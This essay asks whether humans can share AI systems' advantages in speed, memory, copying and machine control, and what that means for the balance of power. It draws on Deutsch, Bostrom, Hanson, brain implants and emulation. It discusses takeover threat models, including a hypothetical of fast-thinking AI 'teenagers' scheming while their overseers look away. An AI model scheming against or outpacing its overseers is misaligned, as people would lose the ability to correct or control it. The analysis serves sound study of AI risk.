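# Whether AI's advantages in speed, memory and copying are also available to humans, and what follows for the balance of power

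## What the question is and the terms it needs

Pocket calculators do arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person, and they have made people better at arithmetic without gaining any influence over them. A calculator has no aims, does nothing until someone presses its keys, and gives the answer to the person using it.

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have some advantages over people because they run on computers. They can work faster, take in more information at once, run as many copies side by side, and operate machines directly. Many writers on the risks of AI expect these advantages to shift power away from humans. Others reply that a computer's powers belong to the people who use it, as a calculator's do, so every gain for AI is also a gain for people. The comparison is hardest to judge for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps without a person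 approving each action. An agent can use a calculator too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives an external calculator app as an example of the extra software that helps AI models with particular tasks. The calculator's user may therefore be an AI system that a person set to work and stopped watching.

### The four advantages

Speed is the simplest of the four. A program can find every mention of a supplier in a company's e-mail archive before a clerk could open the first message. Memory is how much information a system can hold and use. An AI model can draw on entire manuals at once to answer a question about an aircraft's wiring, while an engineer would look up a few pages and rely on training for the rest. Copying means that once one capable system exists, another costs only the hardware to run it, so a firm with one good AI bookkeeper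 can have a hundred within hours. Control of machinery means operating equipment directly, as warehouse software does when it steers every robot on the floor at once.

The comparison of speed, memory and copying comes from a literature on "digital minds", minds that run on computers. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) surveys what might give such minds an edge over people. It classes speed and memory as hardware advantages, because a digital mind can move to a better computer while nobody can drastically upgrade a brain. Even a 10% edge in speed would give the faster mind more than an extra month of thinking each year. The paper lists copying under co-operation and compares it with raising a child, which cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years in the United States and takes two or three decades to produce a working adult. The philosopher Nick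 Bostrom gave a similar list of ten advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reproduces the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom noted that human working memory holds four or five chunks of information at a time, and that a billion copies of one program could pool every hour whatever any of them had learned. Both lists also include other advantages, such as the ability to edit one's own software.

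Neither list includes control of machinery. The nearest item is Bostrom's remark that a machine could take in more data through millions of added sensors, which concerns input rather than action. Control of machinery still belongs with speed, memory and copying, because minds that are fast, well-informed and numerous change nothing physical until they can drive a motor, open a valve or get a person to do so. Bengio and colleagues describe a class of current models that can already take in images and plain-language instructions and return motor commands for a robot.

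Bostrom also distinguished three forms that an intelligence far above the human level could take, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. One example would be a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The reading-group guide compares the three forms to bakers who bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

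The difference between speed and numbers shows up in small tasks. According to the guide, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. Of the four advantages, speed leads to Bostrom's speed superintelligence and copying to collective superintelligence. None corresponds exactly to quality superintelligence, but memory comes closest, since Bostrom thought a larger working memory might let a mind grasp directly what people can only work out by slow calculation. Showing that people can share in AI's speed and numbers therefore does not show that they can share in its quality of thought. Bostrom also expected each form of superintelligence to be able to produce the others eventually, so a lead in speed could turn into a lead in quality.

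### How a model runs

Today's AI systems are built around a model, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, the stored numbers that set how strongly the units of its network influence one another. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a trained model takes far fewer resources. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems, can start one copy or a thousand. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others sell access to the model over the internet without giving customers the weights.

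A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the amount of text or other data it can take into account at once. *Context windows*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens per page. Several Claude models now have windows of a million tokens, some 2,500 pages, although accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. A model can thus take in far more at once than any person and still make poor use of some of it.

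Claims about machine speed need similar care, because some concern what physics permits and others concern what customers can buy. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion text to a book on AI risk, makes the first kind of claim. It notes that transistors switch billions of times a second while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, and argues that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human even if matching one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* makes the second kind, giving the output speed of Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, as 52.8 tokens a second. At that speed the model writes a page in under eight seconds, which is faster than any typist but far less than 10,000 times faster.

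The figure of 52.8 tokens describes one copy. "Fast" can refer to serial speed, which is how quickly a single chain of thought runs, or to throughput, which is how much work all copies and processors together complete in a given time. Adding copies raises throughput but doesn't change serial speed.

An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. In the programmer Simon Willison's definition, an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a command, for instance to open a file. The software carries out the command and puts the result into the context window, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The loop repeats until the model produces an output that ends the task. A developer can let the loop run by itself or require a person to approve each command before it takes effect, which is known as having a human in the loop.

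### Three kinds of access

People can gain a machine's advantage in three ways. With internal access, a person has the advantage in their own mind, as someone with a faster brain would. With tool access, a person uses a machine that has the advantage but makes each decision themselves. With delegated access, an AI agent uses the advantage on a person's behalf and makes the decisions.

Suppose a law firm receives a thousand ten-page documents at six in the evening and needs them translated into English by eight the next morning. A human translator who takes one working day per document would need a thousand days. With internal access, which nobody has today, the translator's brain would run a thousand times faster and the job would fit into a single shift, provided the translator could type fast enough. The translator would have read every page and chosen every word, and would know what the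 documents contained.

With tool access, the translator opens a document, has a model draft the English, then reads the draft, settles the doubtful terms and approves it. At 400 tokens per page, Claude Opus 5 would write each draft in about 76 seconds. But if the translator spends only ten minutes checking each one, the checking alone takes 167 hours, almost a week without sleep, and the translator still misses the deadline.

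Under delegated access the translator gives an agent the folder and goes home. A single copy of the model, working through the documents one after another, would need 21 hours, which is too long. Ten copies would need a little over two. The cost is the same either way: at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which lists $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Opus 5, the four million tokens in and four million out come to about $120, leaving aside any text the model writes to itself while reasoning. More copies help only as far as the work divides, however. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which a job runs

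1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times faster on n processors if a fraction f of it can proceed in parallel. If the copies must first settle a common glossary, and this makes up 5% of the work, a thousand copies finish about twenty times sooner than one.

The translator with the agent meets the deadline but makes only one decision, to hand over the folder. The agent makes all the others, such as picking one reading of an ambiguous clause, standardising the spelling of names, and perhaps skipping a page that was too faint to read. The translator finds out about these choices only by looking for them. Tool access and delegated access differ in who decides, since the model is the same in both cases. Many real arrangements fall in between. A translator who checks thirty of the thousand documents keeps some control over those thirty and very little over the rest.

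Having an ability in one's own head also differs from having a tool that provides it, even when both give the right answer. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on weaknesses in the argument that AI threatens human survival, compares a person who multiplies quickly in their head with one who has to get out a calculator. The first person uses the skill more smoothly and more often. According to the essay, this difference should matter for brief, quick tasks such as comparing grocery prices, but hardly at all for a large financial decision, because getting out the calculator takes a tiny share of the total time. On that view, having the ability rather than the tool matters most when events move fast.

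### The symmetry claim

The symmetry claim is that any gain in speed, memory, copying or control of machinery open to AI systems is equally open to humans. Its meaning depends on the kind of access. The physicist David Deutsch argues, in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, that people could use the technology of a faster-thinking computer to speed up their own thinking. This is a claim about internal access. A manager who observes that anyone can now order a thousand translations overnight is talking about delegated access. The manager's observation is plainly true, but it isn't evidence for Deutsch's claim.

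Whether the claim holds depends on three questions. One is whether people get the gains in kind, meaning the same advantages the AI system has, or get only some of its products. The law firm gets its translations by morning, but nobody on its staff has read the ten thousand pages and can say which of them matter.

Another question is whether the gains arrive at the same time. If an advantage reaches people twenty years after it reaches AI systems, it is equally open to both only in a very loose sense, because a small lead adds up while it lasts. Sotala warned that digital minds might stay weak for a long time and then become much more powerful through a single breakthrough in hardware or software. Human upgrades still in the laboratory at that point would come too late to affect what followed.

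It also matters whether the gains reach everyone. "Humans have access" is true even if only one government or company does. For example, Claude Mythos 5 has the same specifications and price as Claude Fable 5 but lacks the safety classifiers that make Fable 5 decline some requests. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity. There may be good reasons for this restriction, but it gives some people a capability that others do not have.

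### Why the answers bear on power

Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings and the options open to other people. A dam operator has it, and so does an employer who decides which of two towns gets a factory. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. The Oxford Martin School's page on the book, also titled *Superintelligence*, argues that, as a result, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humans could come to depend in the same way on machines that surpassed them.

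An essay on Sotala's paper published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out the argument behind this worry. Harm is likely if some entity is vastly more powerful than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. Future AI systems will probably be vastly more powerful than people, and their goals will probably conflict with human ones. An AI system is called misaligned if its aims differ from those of the people it is meant to serve. The symmetry claim is an objection only to the premise about power. If people gain every advantage that a misaligned AI gains, the AI is no more alarming than a hostile human with the same advantages. According to the essay, such a human would be no worse than what people already live with.

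Even if the symmetry claim is false, the premise about power needs further support. AI Impacts compares Alice, a genius of the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because his society has stored up other people's discoveries and lets him buy a share of them. An AI system's power would likewise depend on the rights, positions and connections that people allowed it, however fast it thought. AI Impacts also considers it plausible that people will own AI systems and keep what those systems earn. In that case, much of the power that comes from speed and copying would go to the owners, and people who own no such systems could lose influence even if no AI had aims of its own.

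## Whether faster hardware and more memory can be added to human minds

The boldest version of the symmetry claim holds that people could build into their own heads whatever hardware makes a machine fast or gives it a large memory. David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, defends this view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and in several interviews. If he is right, any lead AI systems have over people in speed and memory will be temporary.

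### Deutsch's argument

The argument starts from a result in the theory of computation. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that a single machine of this kind, given the right program, can do the work of any other. Computer scientists call a machine with this property universal, or Turing-complete. An ordinary laptop comes very close, falling short only because its memory is finite and it will one day break down. Deutsch told Patel that the brain is Turing-complete as well. From there his reasoning has four steps:

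1. The brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, within the limits of its speed and memory.
2. Speed and memory are therefore the only respects in which one mind's hardware can be better than another's.
3. Any technology that gives a machine more speed or memory can give people more of it too.
4. So no machine can have a lasting hardware advantage over humans.

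Everything else that separates one mind from another is software, by which Deutsch means knowledge, including skills and values, and software can be learned.

One objection is that brains seem to have special parts for special jobs. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some truths may be beyond people, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. On this view, extra speed and memory would not help, because the missing part would be of a different kind. Deutsch replied that a special part is just more computing hardware. He gave the example of a person born without whatever part of the brain produces love. That part connects to the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job. A person fitted with the device would then feel love.

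In *Surviving the Cosmos*, the podcast host Harris (2016) asked Deutsch about minds as far above ours as ours are above a chicken's. Deutsch answered that a chicken lacks the memory for a human mind, but that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge that makes one, if someone put it there by very fine surgery (which he thinks would be immoral). He also doesn't think people are short of memory. Someone deep in conversation isn't using their knowledge of how to play the piano or drive a car, but their brain still has room for it.

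All this makes a strong case against the view that machines could grasp things that people never could, even with unlimited help. But the balance of power also depends on whether people get the extra speed and memory while it still matters.

### What universality leaves out

Turing's result concerns what a machine can compute and sets no limit on how long the computation takes. Deutsch acknowledged this to Patel, using the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. He noted that nobody could solve many cases of it within the age of the universe. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible trips, which for twenty cities comes to about 61 million billion. A person who checked one trip per second would need almost two billion years, while a machine that checked a billion per second would need a little under two years. Cleverer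 programs avoid checking every trip, but they can run on both kinds of hardware. The person and the machine can compute the same thing, but the person would be too slow to be useful to a delivery firm.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that a universal computer could in theory converse in any language, drive a car and change a baby, but only with unlimited time and computing power. Deutsch observed that the chip in his washing machine is universal, because programming a general-purpose chip became cheaper than building a special circuit. Pinker replied that the washing machine's chip would be poorly suited to playing video games or recording their conversation. Deutsch agreed that games need powerful graphics chips, but maintained that the main thing a universal machine lacks is knowledge.

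*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a summary of a blogger's critique of Deutsch, calls it a category mistake to infer equal intelligence from universality. No physical system has the unlimited memory of a Turing machine, so every real mind has limits, which differ from one mind to another.

Deutsch's remarks on memory don't remove this difficulty, because they concern storage, while Bostrom's figure of four or five chunks concerns working memory. Deutsch is probably right that few people run out of room for new facts, but spare storage doesn't enlarge working memory. If a theory makes sense only when someone considers thirty of its parts together, too little working memory could keep people from understanding it at all, and a difference in quantity would then have the same effect as a difference in kind.

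Software also takes time to install in a human mind, because the person has to learn it. Deutsch's example is Brett Hall, who has often said he would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing in Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but Deutsch predicts that he will never want to enough to do it. A developer who has one AI system that speaks Mandarin only has to copy a file to get a second.

Deutsch answers most of these objections by saying that people can add hardware. His case therefore depends on the third step, that people can have whatever speed and memory a machine has.

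### Einstein's pencil

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch considers the worry that the world may be too complicated for human brains. He argues that if the brain lacks only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." In the conversation with Harris, he described language, which lets several people work on one problem, as an earlier aid of this kind and computer implants as a later one.

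A pencil can help with a calculation while the person using it does the understanding. Suppose a physicist fills forty pages with a calculation. The paper keeps the intermediate steps, and the physicist rereads them and corrects mistakes. At the end, the physicist remembers a single equation and can think it over, question it and apply it to another problem.

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment supports the opposite view. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by looking up rules in a book. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand them. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the man and the book together.

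The physicist and the man in the room both rely on paper, but they differ in how much they learn that they can use for something else. A lot of work with computers resembles the Chinese room in this respect. A mathematician can check a very long computer-written proof line by line, become certain that the theorem is true, and still not know why it is true or what to try next.

Deutsch could reply that this is an engineering problem. If an added device exchanged signals with the brain as neurons do, there would be no sensible line between the person and the device, and someone whose brain grew this way over several years might come to think of the new parts as their own. That seems right, but the argument then depends on a device of that sort, and pencils are no evidence that one is coming. In his answer to Patel, Deutsch treated using a fast computer and making "our thinking go just as fast"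 as the same thing. People already use fast computers, which is tool access, but nobody can yet think at a computer's speed, which would be internal access.

### How far behind people would be

Patel objected to the idea that human brains could be expanded "arbitrarily and easily", then turned to Deutsch's views on software. Six years earlier, Deutsch had told Harris that people could easily enlarge their brains to take in a terabyte of knowledge, but added that he meant easy in principle, because no law of physics forbids it. He said implants would improve along with computers "in the long run".

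Harris pressed Deutsch on the delay, asking him to imagine AI systems as teenagers who are no cleverer than their parents but think a million times faster. If the parents look away for a week, the teenagers will have had about 20,000 years to scheme. Deutsch answered that such a gap could not open all at once. Before the teenagers had done 20,000 years of thinking, they would have done one year, and at that point they would want to bring people along. If they were only five years ahead, people could adopt their ideas or argue them out of the bad ones. He added that machines that took years to pull far ahead would come before machines that took minutes, and that the slower ones would be based on "brain add-on technology", which people could use too.

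This answer assumes that machine speed rises in small steps and that each step reaches human brains before the next one arrives. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the second assumption. Suppose that the speed of machines doubles every d years, and that each improvement takes L years to reach people's brains. People then always think on hardware that is L years out of date, and the newest machines are ahead by a factor of

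2^(L/d)

If the delay before people can add new hardware to their minds equals one doubling time, machines are twice as fast as people. If speed doubles every year and the delay is ten years, machines are 1,024 times as fast. People catch up with today's machines after ten years, but by then newer machines are ahead by the same factor. Each machine's advantage is therefore temporary, although the newest machines always have one.

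Harris also asked what would happen if building superhuman AI turned out to be easier than working out how the brain encodes thoughts. People might then need the AI to tell them how to link up with it. Deutsch called these assumptions about timing "a bit implausible" but accepted them for the sake of argument. He compared the situation to meeting our descendants from 20,000 years in the future, whose values would look strange to us anyway. Harris replied that his scenario was worse because it would happen quickly and to people now alive.

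In the dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch gave another reason to expect AI to progress gradually. A system has to do science to get better hardware, and experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. This is a good point, but it applies even more to brains. Engineers can test a new chip on a bench, while testing an implant requires surgeons, volunteers and years of follow-up. Pinker himself used the clinical trial as an example of knowledge that nobody can hurry.

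Near the end of his discussion of AI with Harris, Deutsch accepted a distinction between what the theory of computation guarantees and what he hopes human societies will manage, "if we play our cards right". When people could have faster brains is a matter of hope in this sense. The best evidence about the timing comes from the devices surgeons have implanted in people's heads.

### Brain implants in 2026

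A brain-computer interface picks up electrical activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a computer. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance's *The Merge* describes its first user, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident at a lake. In January 2024 a surgeon cut a circle out of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying tiny electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Arbaugh, who before the operation used a computer with a stick held in his mouth, now moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go.

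The number of Neuralink users has grown slowly. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported 21 in January. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the company said in late November that it had more than 30. According to the fan site ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, Neuralink once showed investors a plan for 38 users by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. It had 19 at the end of 2025, and the November figure is a little over a quarter of the 2026 target.

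Neuralink has also received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to support a request to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be able to take part. Silverman notes that the company hasn't announced the trial's size or end date, and that the implant remains experimental. Musk has promised high-volume production. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push*, Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival firm INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, took that to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands.

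Other companies are at a similar stage. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, June 2026) describes the more advanced firms as moving from small feasibility studies to pivotal trials. It also reports on a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company Cortec, supports his recovery of movement and lets him control a computer. Paradromics, of Austin, Texas, began human trials this year of an implant that turns intended speech into digital text or sound, and in October the company received permission to recruit from anywhere in the United States. Science Corp is already allowed to sell its implant for blind people in Europe, according to *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, July 2026).

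Engineers usually rate these devices in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. In a 2017 Stanford University study, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, the best of three volunteers reached 3.7 bits per second, four times the previous record. By January 2026, according to Tesla North, a Neuralink user named Nick had passed 10 within a week of starting. Able-bodied people with a mouse manage 8 to 10. The tests may not match exactly, but taken at face value the best result has grown 2.7-fold in about nine years, doubling roughly every six years. Typing by thought has improved more slowly. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a paralysed person typed 110 characters a minute, about 22 words, against 90 characters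 for an earlier system based on imagined handwriting.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second, for the company's own device on its own benchmark. If users ever reach such rates in daily life, the trend above will look far too pessimistic. Even then, a faster connection between a brain and a computer would not make the person think faster.

The same reservation applies to all the implants that work as controls. They transmit a person's intentions to a machine, so in the terms used here they improve tool access. This is an enormous gain for people who cannot move their hands, but for anyone else the best Neuralink result is about as good as a mouse. None of these devices speeds up a chain of thought or adds a fifth or sixth item to working memory. Vance presents Arbaugh as the forerunner of "the Merge", Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human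 and artificial intelligence become one, but so far Arbaugh's implant only lets him control a cursor.

AI models have changed faster. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had a context window of 512 tokens. Several current Claude models have million-token windows, almost 2,000 times as large, which is a doubling about every nine months. Context windows and cursor control are very different, and neither measures intelligence, but the comparison suggests that the formula above is too favorable to people, since it assumes that human hardware improves at the same rate as machines and merely starts later. If human hardware also improves more slowly, the gap widens every year. A developer can also give every customer access to a new model on the day it goes online, while an implant user who wants newer electrodes needs another operation.

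Progress on brain implants has been slow, partly for reasons that may be temporary. Surgeons implant devices in patients to restore lost abilities, regulators are rightly cautious about opening skulls, and the market is tiny. Hardly anyone has tried to make a healthy brain faster, although Paradromics describes its purpose as restoring and enhancing human abilities. Progress could speed up a good deal with far more money and better neuroscience, much of which AI might do.

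Even an excellent implant would face a further obstacle, which follows from Amdahl's law. If an implant takes over a fraction f of the steps in a chain of thought and does them instantly, the whole chain runs at most

1 / (1 − f)

times faster, because the remaining steps still go at the speed of neurons. An implant that took over half of a person's thinking would at best double its speed. To think a thousand times faster, a person would have to move 99.9% of the steps to the machine. At that point there is little biological thinking left to speed up, and the sensible plan would be to move all of it.

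### Emulating a whole brain

That plan is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides it into three kinds of work: recording how neurons behave in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and building a computer model that combines the recordings and the map.

Brain mapping has made the most visible progress. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which Google made with the Janelia research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and other partners. It appears to be the largest complete map of an adult animal's nervous system so far. BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* reports that it contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Tom's Hardware's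 *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that within days hobbyists had connected simulations based on the map to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64.

Simulation has reached the fly too. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae in a virtual world. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that nobody scripted or recorded these movements. They come from a model of 139,255 neurons and some fifty million connections, copied from a real fly's brain. The model treats each neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which in its simplest form follows the equation

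τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting level, I the current arriving from other neurons, R the neuron's electrical resistance, and τ a constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires, signals the neurons it connects to, and resets. This simple rule plus a wiring diagram produces recognisable fly behaviour, which is more than many neuroscientists expected.

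The simulated fly, however, cannot form memories, because Eon's model has no rules for plasticity, the process by which experience strengthens some connections in a living brain and weakens others. The model's connections stay as they were when the fly died. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, a survey of the mapping projects, concludes that understanding how a brain works takes much more than a map of its connections. The lack of memory may be tolerable in a simulated fly, but a person emulated in the same way could not follow a conversation.

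A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 500,000 times as many as the new fly map, which took ten years to make. Mapping capacity would have to double nineteen times before a human brain could be mapped in the same time. If it doubled every two years, that ten-year project could begin around 2064, or in 2045 if it doubled every year. These dates assume that size is the only difficulty.

Running an emulation may be the easier part. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2008 roadmap that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 calculations a second if a network of simple firing neurons is detailed enough, and about 10^22 if the electrical activity along each neuron's branches matters. A leading AI chip today performs about 10^15, so one emulated person would need roughly a thousand to ten million chips. Large data centres already hold many times the number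 of chips needed for the lower estimate, but nobody has a map of a human brain to run on them.

### Hanson's emulated workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes these difficulties are solved and explores what would follow. He also assumes that emulations, which he calls ems, arrive before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. In his scenario, employers scan a small number of exceptionally productive people and copy the best of them in vast numbers. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an hour of an em's own time costs about the same whether it runs fast or slow. Hanson expects a typical em to run around a thousand times faster than a human.

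The rest of the book follows largely from those assumptions. Because anyone can copy a good worker for the price of the hardware, wages fall until they barely cover that price. The economy doubles every month or so. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em experiences it as one or two thousand years. Biological humans can't live on such wages, so they stop working. They begin the era owning nearly everything, and those who have invested in the em economy grow rich very quickly, but those with no savings, insurance or generous relatives may starve.

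Ems come closer than anything else to the equality that Deutsch has in mind. An em can speed up by moving to more hardware, as an AI system can, and can copy itself just as easily. An AI that gained influence over people purely by being faster and more numerous would have no such advantage over a population of ems with the same computers.

An unaltered em would still fall short of AI in working memory, which would be no larger than a human's, so it could not take in a thousand pages at once. Someone would have to redesign the emulated brain to change that, and Hanson doubts that ems could alter themselves very much, because a scan copies a brain without explaining how it works. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* raises the worry that a radically augmented person would have a new kind of intelligence. A thorough redesign could therefore give the em a machine's memory, but the result might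 not be recognisably human.

It is also unclear how much a biological person gains from having an em. Take a lawyer whose em runs a thousand times faster than she does. After a day the em has lived through nearly three years, and after a week it has lived through nineteen, with its own clients, friends and opinions. If it works for her, she can delegate work to an agent that began with her memories and has since added nineteen years of its own, but her own brain is no faster than before.

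The lawyer might also not be there to employ her em. The methods used to map fly brains require a dead brain, which researchers preserve and image in extremely thin layers. If human scanning had the same requirement, she would have to die to become an em. She would gain a fast mind only if the em were the same person as her, and philosophers have argued about such cases for decades without settling them. People who believed the em would be someone else would have good reason to refuse the scan, and their thinking would remain limited by the speed of their neurons.

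The symmetry claim can thus be true of emulated people but not of people with bodies. Which group matters more depends partly on timing, and events have gone against Hanson's assumption. By late 2026 companies were selling AI agents to the public, while the most advanced emulation of an animal was of a fly, and it had no memory. Machines seem likely to have their advantages for years, perhaps decades, before any person can be emulated and share them. AI may shorten the wait, since it already helps researchers turn brain images into maps. People would then depend on the faster machines to work out how to catch up with them, much as Harris feared.

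## How much of a machine's speed a person can use

Until someone emulates a human brain, people can use a machine's speed only by giving the machine work and handling the results. How much they gain depends on which kind of speed the machine has and how often the work has to wait for a person.

Increasing throughput can reduce serial speed. Cerebras (2026), a company that makes chips for running AI models, explains that when an operator splits a large model across many chips, the chips have to synchronise after every layer of the network. Each added chip leaves less calculation for the others but slows the synchronising. Beyond a certain number, adding a chip makes a single answer take longer, even if the data centre produces more answers per hour. Throughput matters more to a company with ten thousand invoices to check, but a company whose website has just gone down needs serial speed, because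 its engineers can't choose the next test until they have seen the result of the last one.

### Neurons and transistors

In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 firings a second and a microprocessor's at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. If thinking sped up by the same ratio, a machine would do an office worker's year of thinking in less than a second, far faster than any existing system.

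The ratio is misleading because a neuron does far more work in firing than a transistor does in switching. Before a neuron fires, it combines signals from thousands of others, and a computer needs a great many operations to imitate that. The brain also makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once. Bostrom points out that anything a person does in under a second, such as recognising a friend's face, can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, perhaps only a few dozen. Transistor speed matters most in tasks that need a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, which pocket calculators handle much better than brains do.

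The estimate of 10,000 times human speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* already makes a large allowance for this. But it leaves out the work a neuron does in "deciding" whether to fire, and it applies only once somebody knows how to make a computer do the right calculations.

Today's models lose most of their hardware's speed advantage. A chip running at two billion cycles a second goes through about 33 million cycles per token if the model writes 60 tokens a second. According to Cerebras, the main delay on ordinary chips is moving data, because the model's weights are stored in separate memory and must be sent to the processor again for every token. The company's own chip, a whole silicon wafer the size of a dinner plate, has memory beside its processing cores and runs the same models many times faster.

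### How fast models write

*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives speeds of 56 to 69 tokens a second for these two leading models, depending on the setting. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 60 tokens a second is about 2,700 words a minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives people's reading speed for non-fiction as 238 words a minute. The average person in a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024). The models therefore write about eleven times faster than people read and about fifty times faster than they type.

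Customers can now buy access to models that write far faster than a person can read. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, fourteen times its usual speed. That is nearly 34,000 words a minute, more than 140 times a reader's speed. In October, Dion Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) reported a speed gain of up to eight times for a newer model on Nvidia's chips. Artificial Analysis measured the highest speed cited here, 981 tokens a second, for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights, on Cerebras hardware. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), that is 23 times the median speed among companies offering the same model.

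Answers arrive later than a model's writing speed suggests, because the strongest models reason at length before they reply. At their highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra took 265 seconds to produce its first token and Claude Fable 5.1 took 191. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the highest-scoring model takes an average of 41.5 minutes per task. A person could in principle check on its work during that time, but if it wrote 60 tokens a second throughout, it would produce about 112,000 words, which would take nearly eight hours to read.

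### Ten bits per second

Reading is among the faster things people do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. The two neuroscientists asked how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignored differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives

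2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

This is equivalent to picking one of 1,024 possible actions every second.

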